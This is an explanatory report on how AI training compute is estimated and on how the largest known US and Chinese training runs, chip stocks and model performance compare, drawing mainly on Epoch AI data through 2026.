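# US and Chinese developers among the largest AI training runs

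## How is a training run measured and assigned to a country?

A training run is the process that turns data into an AI model. The developer passes text, images or other data through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months and cost tens of millions of dollars or more. American companies carried out most of the largest publicly known runs, and Chinese companies carried out most of the rest. The apparent gap between the two countries depends on how one measures a run, which runs one can find, and what makes a model American or Chinese.

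The usual measure of a training run is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip performs each second. Training compute matters because, across many models, more of it has been associated with better performance, and because developers and outsiders can estimate it before a model is released. It has recently become less closely tied to performance, since developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

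Few developers publish how much compute they use in a training run. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 models. According to Epoch AI's field guide, only 38% of them have a training compute value.

Two round numbers, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, serve as cut-offs for a large run. The lower is roughly the scale of GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model for which Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act (July 2026 text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page), regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra obligations. This threshold now covers many models besides the most advanced ones, which the European Commission describes it as a way to capture. The higher cut-off separates the recent frontier from the rest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models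 will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI put the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Direct estimates

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations that the model's design requires. A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token the chips first run a forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and then a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the cost of each. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass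 takes twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, is a convenient test of the formula because Meta disclosed the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion is 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token, and multiplying by 15.6 × 10^12 tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. The formula omits part of the attention mechanism's computation, which grows with the length of the text. Including it raised Erben and colleagues' total by about 7%, to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

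The distinction between active and total parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token takes about a tenth as much compute to train as a conventional model of the same total size on the same data. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute, and so is the amount of data alone. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet its training compute was only 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

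The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved

The last term, utilisation, is needed because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. During the main stage, Meta ran 16,384 of these chips at about 400 trillion FLOP/s each, or 41% of peak. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying by that speed gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% above the operation count. Part of the gap may come from chip time lost to interruptions, and the speed also varied between stages, from 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s.

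Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method needs a utilisation figure that outsiders usually have to guess. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulators, because developers guard details of their architecture and data more closely than their chip use. In their review of earlier work, the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some inputs. The EU asks for more precision from developers, who know the inputs. They may use either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

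Outsiders' estimates have much wider margins of error. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the number of chips and the training time come from second-hand reports.

A run's total also depends on which operations are counted. Epoch AI adds up pre-training (the long first phase on general data) and later fine-tuning. It does not adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on an 8-bit number counts the same as one on a 32-bit number. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to account for. Erben and colleagues would count at most the computing needed to run the stronger model, not the computing used to train it. A distilled model's total can therefore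 omit a large run that contributed to its ability.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Where a developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI may use an imputed estimate, a guess at training compute based on the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Its researchers collect scores for models whose compute they know and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then use the curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach a given score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Because training methods improve over time, they fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

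To test the procedure, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | Developer's country | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | China | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | China | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
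| Qwen-2.5 72B | China | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | US | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | US | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |

The estimates for all three Chinese models were too high, and the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B exceeded the 10^25 threshold although its true compute is below it. The curve infers compute from a model's score, so it overestimates compute when a developer gets an unusually good score from little compute. Distillation would also raise the estimate. However, three models are too few to establish a bias specific to China, and the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 exceeded the threshold by a wider margin.

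The error matters most for models near a threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, with training compute imputed at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure were as inflated as the one for DeepSeek-V2, the true value would be about 8 × 10^24 and the model would drop off the list. Several American entries are uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, has an imputed value of 1.6 × 10^25, although Epoch AI has separate reasons to think its scale was similar to GPT-4's.

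Imputation also fails for reasoning models, which do extensive computation before answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict. Epoch AI gives no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3, but lists them as probably above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI has the chips for such a run and probably built them on a model trained with that much compute.

### How Epoch AI searches for large runs

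Researchers can estimate the size of a training run only if they know about the model. To compile the mid-2025 list of 33 models, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It exhaustively reviewed seven companies because it judged that they had enough hardware for a very large run: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the only Chinese company among them. It checked other developers briefly at most, or noticed them through their test scores.

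Epoch AI partly made up for this with a separate search of two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena. There it set a lower bar, examining every model that scored above systems known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP. But in a January 2025 analysis of Chinese training trends, Epoch AI acknowledged that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse because its staff find Chinese-language documents harder to discover, though it believed the problem was small for models near the frontier. Searching leaderboards also tends to miss large runs that produced mediocre models, and no public search can find a model that its developer has kept secret.

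The list relies heavily on judgement for video models, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared their output quality with that of a Meta model trained on slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and considered how many chips each developer had. On that basis it included OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2. It put two strong Chinese video models, Kling and Seedance, in a group of 22 models that it thought were under the threshold but could not rule out. That decision may well be right, but it means that the count partly depends on the gap in hardware, because believing that a developer has few chips is a reason to leave its model out.

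Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned variants separately. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one entry because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. Without this rule, the list would fill up with near-duplicates, because the database includes the underlying model's compute in each variant's total. Anyone who adapted Llama 3.1 405B for a few thousand dollars would appear to have carried out a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also expected EU regulators to treat most variants as part of the original model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines largely bear this out. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. When countries are compared, only the developer that paid for the large run gets credit, so a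 Chinese adaptation of an American model adds nothing to China's count, and vice versa.

### Assigning a country

A model is assigned to the country where its developer has its headquarters. In its analysis of Chinese trends, Epoch AI labelled a model "Developed in China" if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters in the People's Republic of China, so a joint American and Chinese project would have counted as Chinese. The main database can list several countries for a model and has a "Multinational" label for organisations that belong to more than one country.

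Google DeepMind is the most prominent developer that is hard to assign to one country. The laboratory is based in London, but its parent company is in California, and Epoch AI's database treats Google and Google DeepMind as separate organisations. Its Gemini models count as American if they are assigned by parent company. Counting them as British instead would lower the American total without changing the Chinese one. Similarly, a ByteDance model counts as Chinese even if some of the researchers who built it work in Singapore or the United States.

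A training run is assigned to the country where its developer is headquartered, regardless of where the chips are. If a Chinese company trains a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, the run counts as Chinese. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach many of them through cloud services. Counting models by headquarters can therefore give a different picture of the US and China than mapping data centres by territory.

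### Comparing stocks of chips

Developers use many kinds of chip, so comparing the hardware behind the runs requires another unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). It expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. The unit reflects only specified peak speed, so two stocks of equal H100e can train at different speeds if one has slower memory or a weaker network.

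Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, while many of Google's chips serve outside customers or parts of Google other than Google DeepMind.

At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, 16,384 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 FLOP in nearly six months. With 100,000 H100s, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about a month.

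## How many of the largest runs are American and how many Chinese?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. By developer headquarters, 26 are American, 4 are Chinese and 3 are from elsewhere. The list is the best starting point for a count, though developers in both countries have released newer models since.

| Developer | Country | Models listed | Largest numerical estimate (FLOP) |
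|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Inflection | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2 and 2.5) |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
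| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

American companies developed 79% of the models but make up only 7 of the 12 developers. Three of the other developers are Chinese and two are from other countries. The American lead is larger in models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have many above the threshold, while ByteDance and Huawei have one each and Zhipu has two. If Google's models were counted as British, 20 models would be American.

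Several of the best-known Chinese developers are absent: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Published figures put DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of models and their training data. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, then by six, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B came closer, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

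### How firm the 26 to 4 split is

One of the four Chinese models, GLM-4-Plus, is included on the basis of an imputed estimate, and removing it would leave three. The American total is even less certain. Epoch AI labels nine estimates on the list "high-precision", six for American models (Inflection-2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Grok-2 and Grok-3) and three for Chinese models (Doubao-pro, GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra). The ratio of American to Chinese models is therefore 2 to 1 among the best-documented models, compared with 6.5 to 1 on the full list. Epoch AI labels the estimates for all 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as less precise, because those companies publish little about how they train their models.

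Eight American models have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them based on their performance and their developers' hardware. Two of the eight, OpenAI's o1 and o3, may also break Epoch AI's rule against counting variants of the same model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, which is already on the list, the rule would remove both.

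These doubts could remove several models from the American total, but it would still be well above the Chinese total. Many of the weaker estimates are two to six times the threshold, so most would have to be far too high for the gap to close. Even if all 22 of the models that Epoch AI could not rule out were Chinese and above the threshold, the two countries would be level at 26 each.

### How the ratio changes with the cut-off

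The American share is higher among larger runs. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual statistical report, counts notable models of any size, using Epoch AI's criteria for importance. A model can qualify through citations, wide use, high training cost, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance, so a small but influential model counts as much as a large one.

| Models counted | US | China | US models per Chinese model |
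|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, any size, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Notable, any size, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| At least 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 list | 26 | 4 | 6.5 |
| At least 4 × 10^25 FLOP, same list, numerical estimates only | 6 | 0 | – |
| At least 10^26 FLOP, same list, numerical estimates only | 2 | 0 | – |

A count of models above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the lower threshold, falls near the top of this table. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributed over half of the known models at that scale to the United States and a quarter to China, whose share was growing. The European Union had 45 models and the United Kingdom had 41. Coverage is less complete at this scale. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

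China doubled its yearly output of notable models between 2024 and 2025, while the American figure rose by a quarter. Chinese developers are therefore catching up in the number of models that matter by some measure, but this is weak evidence about the largest runs. The mid-2025 list has no Chinese model above 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. Opus 4's place above 10^26 is speculative. Epoch AI thought that Anthropic had almost certainly used more compute to train it than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it is a larger model, but the estimate was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which starts well below 10^26.

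Adding up compute instead of counting models avoids having to choose a cut-off. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* sums the estimated training compute of Epoch AI's notable models by publication year, dividing a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. In the August 2026 data, the United States and China together account for nearly all of the compute. But the sum includes only models with a numerical estimate, so it can understate the American share by leaving out American flagship models whose developers disclose nothing.

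### Chinese flagships in 2026

Epoch AI's database is still the main public record in late 2026, but its coverage of the largest runs has become sparser. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, and it gave no split by country. Several leading Chinese developers publish the formula's inputs, so going through them one by one can partly fill the gap for China.

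| Developer | Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | 2026 flagship | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Kimi K3 | unknown, probably 1–3 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | latest Qwen | unknown |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | latest Doubao | unknown |
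| Baidu | – | unknown | latest Ernie | unknown |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | GLM-5.2 | unknown |

**Moonshot AI**'s technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to its model card. Neither the card nor the launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) gives the number of training tokens, so K3's training compute is unknown, but the parameter count narrows the range considerably.

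Training K3 takes about 6.24 × 10^11 operations per token, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP with 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 with 160 trillion. K3 is very probably above the lower threshold, because 16 trillion tokens is only 3% more than Moonshot used for K2, developers usually give a larger model more data, and other Chinese companies had already used well over 16 trillion. Reaching 10^26 would take more than four times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. With 36 trillion tokens, K3 would come to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would need about 61 trillion to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two years earlier.

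Later training stages add to this total. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report, the company trained nine specialised "teacher" models and distilled them into one. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which the model practises and takes tests). The number of sandboxes cannot be converted into FLOP without knowing how much text the model processed in each. But for K3 to reach 10^26 FLOP, these stages would have to use several times as much compute as a pre-training run of ordinary length.

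**DeepSeek.** V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, under half as many as K3. The technical guide *DeepSeek V4* gives 33 trillion training tokens, for which the formula yields 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold and about three times V3's compute. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, citing DeepSeek's documents, lists "more than 32T" tokens, or at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula omits part of the attention computation and all later training, so the true total could easily exceed 10^25. V4 Pro is about as likely to belong on the list as not.

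There is no public figure for the compute used to train Alibaba's current Qwen flagship. If Alibaba again trained on 36 trillion tokens, a model with about 46 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than V4 Pro has, would cross 10^25 FLOP. A Qwen model above the threshold is therefore quite possible.

The compute used to train the current flagships of ByteDance, Baidu and Z.ai is also unknown. ByteDance is the most likely of the three to have done a large run that nobody has counted. Its Doubao-pro already had the highest direct estimate of any Chinese model on the mid-2025 list, and it was the only Chinese company in Epoch AI's exhaustive review. Z.ai passed the threshold with GLM-4, but that does not show how much compute GLM-5.2 took, because a newer model with fewer active parameters can take less than an older one. Baidu had no model on the list, and the inputs needed to estimate the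 compute for a recent one are not available.

Adding K3 would bring the Chinese total to five, and V4 Pro might make it six. These are minimum figures because four of the six developers could have further runs above 10^25. No Chinese model comes near 10^26 based on the published inputs. GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra have higher estimates than V4 Pro, a much more recent flagship, so the list of large runs is a poor guide to which Chinese models are best.

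### American runs that the count misses

The leading American companies disclose so little that it is no longer clear how many models besides Grok 4 should be added to the 26. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, which would imply that someone had far exceeded Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026. Either growth slowed or, more plausibly, larger runs took place and outsiders lack the details to estimate their compute.

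A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* used Anthropic's prices to guess that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Claude Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. These sizes are consistent with the prices if Anthropic earns a gross margin of about 80%. If the models were trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would take about 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, respectively. The gap between them and Kimi K3 would be wider if Anthropic also used more data. The commenter points out that when a developer divides a compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the two grow in proportion, so compute rises with the square of the active parameters.

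These estimates are weak mainly because outsiders do not know the margin. Another reader objected that the prices show only that one Anthropic model is roughly twice the size of another. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens needs about 505 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP, so Opus 4.8 would fall short if the guess of its size were a third too high. Mythos 5 would still pass if its true size were half the guess. The commenter's first estimate for K3, 65 billion active parameters, was well below the 104 billion that Moonshot later published. The guesses make it likely that Anthropic has crossed the higher threshold, but they are too rough to justify counting particular models.

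A new American flagship model may also use less training compute than the one before it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, the better model, had probably used less training compute. It explained that OpenAI had found a way to improve performance with less compute, by starting from a smaller model and giving it more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. GPT-5 may therefore fall below a compute threshold that GPT-4.5 reached.

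This comparison weakens some of the reasoning behind the mid-2025 list. Epoch AI placed GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 shows that better performance need not mean more compute. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. The list gives an imputed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. However, Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, which would suggest more than 10^26 FLOP.

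The count also omits models that companies never announced, though in May 2025 Epoch AI expected the largest models of any period to generally become public, with smaller ones more likely to stay hidden. Firms use the compute several months before they release a model, so when Epoch AI compared companies' research spending with their final training runs, it matched the spending to models released a quarter later. A count of the models available in December 2026 therefore mostly covers runs from earlier in the year, and it leaves out experiments and abandoned runs in both countries.

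### Epoch AI's projection for 2027

A forecast is another way to check how many runs are missing from the public record. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It first projected the largest run of each year from investment, hardware prices and training length. It then spread the other models below that maximum, following the distribution of compute since 2010. Finally, it extrapolated the yearly number of notable models, drew that many from the distribution and counted how many exceeded the threshold. The projection does not divide the models by country.

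Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and September 2026 summary together name only three models above 10^26: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. That is well short of even the conservative figure, with a month to go. But the projection covers only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and that group shrinks when developers stop disclosing information. This was already a problem for 2023, when Epoch AI had compute values for only 44 of 70 notable base models.

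The true number of runs is probably higher than three. If the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) had each trained two models at this scale, the total would match the conservative figure of ten. Reaching the median of thirty would take six models each in the two years since Grok-3, or one every four months, not counting further training of existing models. The conservative figure therefore seems more plausible than the median, although no public data can settle the question. Chinese developers would change the result little. To reach this scale, K3, the largest Chinese model for which a calculation is possible, would need to have used at least four times as much compute as its size and the usual amount of data suggest.

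## How large is the gap in computing power, and what does it do to performance?

The gap in computing power can be measured by the size of single training runs, the compute a single developer has, or the national stock of chips. The United States is well ahead on all three. These measures can differ because a country with many chips can still have small training runs if its companies split the chips among themselves or use them mainly to serve customers. American models also perform better, though by much less than one would expect from the gap in compute.

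### Single training runs

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of the largest training runs in China with those in the rest of the world. For each group, it took the language and multimodal models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest to date when they came out. This gave 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the logarithm of training compute and allowed each line to bend once. The Chinese line bends in October 2021. From then on, training compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in China and 4.8 a year elsewhere. At its own pace, China would have needed about two years to reach the level the other group had already reached, which implies that the largest runs elsewhere used about eight times as much compute.

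These rates depend on the choice of model. Tracking only the largest run in each group gives growth of 3.1 times a year in China and 4.2 elsewhere. Another way of choosing the best fit gives 3.5 and 4.3, and shortens the lag to about a year and a half. China grows more slowly in every version, but the ratio between the two groups would widen by about 66% a year at the main rates and by only 23% at rates of 3.5 and 4.3.

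By April 2026 the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI found the trend hard to interpret because the best models are not always the ones with the most training compute. Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, probably perform poorly for their size. The ratio depends heavily on the models compared. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That would make it another Chinese model above the lower threshold. Grok 4 took about 33 times as much, but GPT-5, at a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, took only about four times as much.

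### The compute a developer commands

A developer needs compute for its largest training run, for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for all these purposes in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
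| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure has good support. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI separately calculated a figure of 1.64 million H100e from OpenAI's reported cloud spending (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Anthropic's figure relies mainly on an estimate by its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how many of their parent companies' chips the two labs use.

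There appears to be no comparable public series for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats Chinese customers as a single group. The best company-level evidence comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. This ratio probably overstates the gap between the two countries' biggest developers, because MiniMax and Z.ai are fairly small and ByteDance and Alibaba have far larger businesses behind them.

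Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in a January 2026 discussion that American compute might be 10 to 100 times as large as China's (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Lin added that American companies put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet existing commitments.

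### Why final runs take a minority of research compute

Before training the model it will release, a developer runs smaller-scale experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models it never publishes. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on final training runs. They converted each model's training compute into chip-hours, multiplied those by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and compared the result with the company's total spending on research compute.

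| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024–Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024–H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These shares are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's training spending went to the video model Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer.

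OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 35 to 1 on research compute but by only 15 to 1 on final runs. Comparing released models can therefore understate the difference in research capacity. Chinese developers could narrow the gap in run size by cutting back on experiments, but they would then know less about which methods are worth scaling up.

### National stocks of chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives national shares based on customs records and domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

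A count by location leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes an estimate of them, and puts the total China can use at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are in other countries. The total is roughly 14% of the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it falls to 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. The rented part is the least certain, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million.

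ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that distance hardly matters for training and that China's restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The objection is convincing, since the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre.

Not all American chips go to frontier AI either. The five developers in the table above probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI used 10–15%. Even so, the median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese users.

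The national stock does not directly limit the size of a single run. At the speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, 2.8 million H100e would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a day. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It would need about five weeks if its chips ran as efficiently as H100s, which is doubtful. A Chinese run of that size is therefore probably feasible, but it would take scarce chips away from customers and experiments.

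### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI measures the difference in performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts how long ago the best American model was at the same level. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

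Stanford's AI Index appears to show a much smaller gap. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Lynch concludes that China has nearly erased the American lead.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a small percentage gap can correspond to many months of progress. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 on the ECI and Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scores 145.3, a difference of 8.7 points, or about 6%. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8.7 points take more than seven months. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 16%.

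The performance gap also depends on the test. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end code based on human preferences, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

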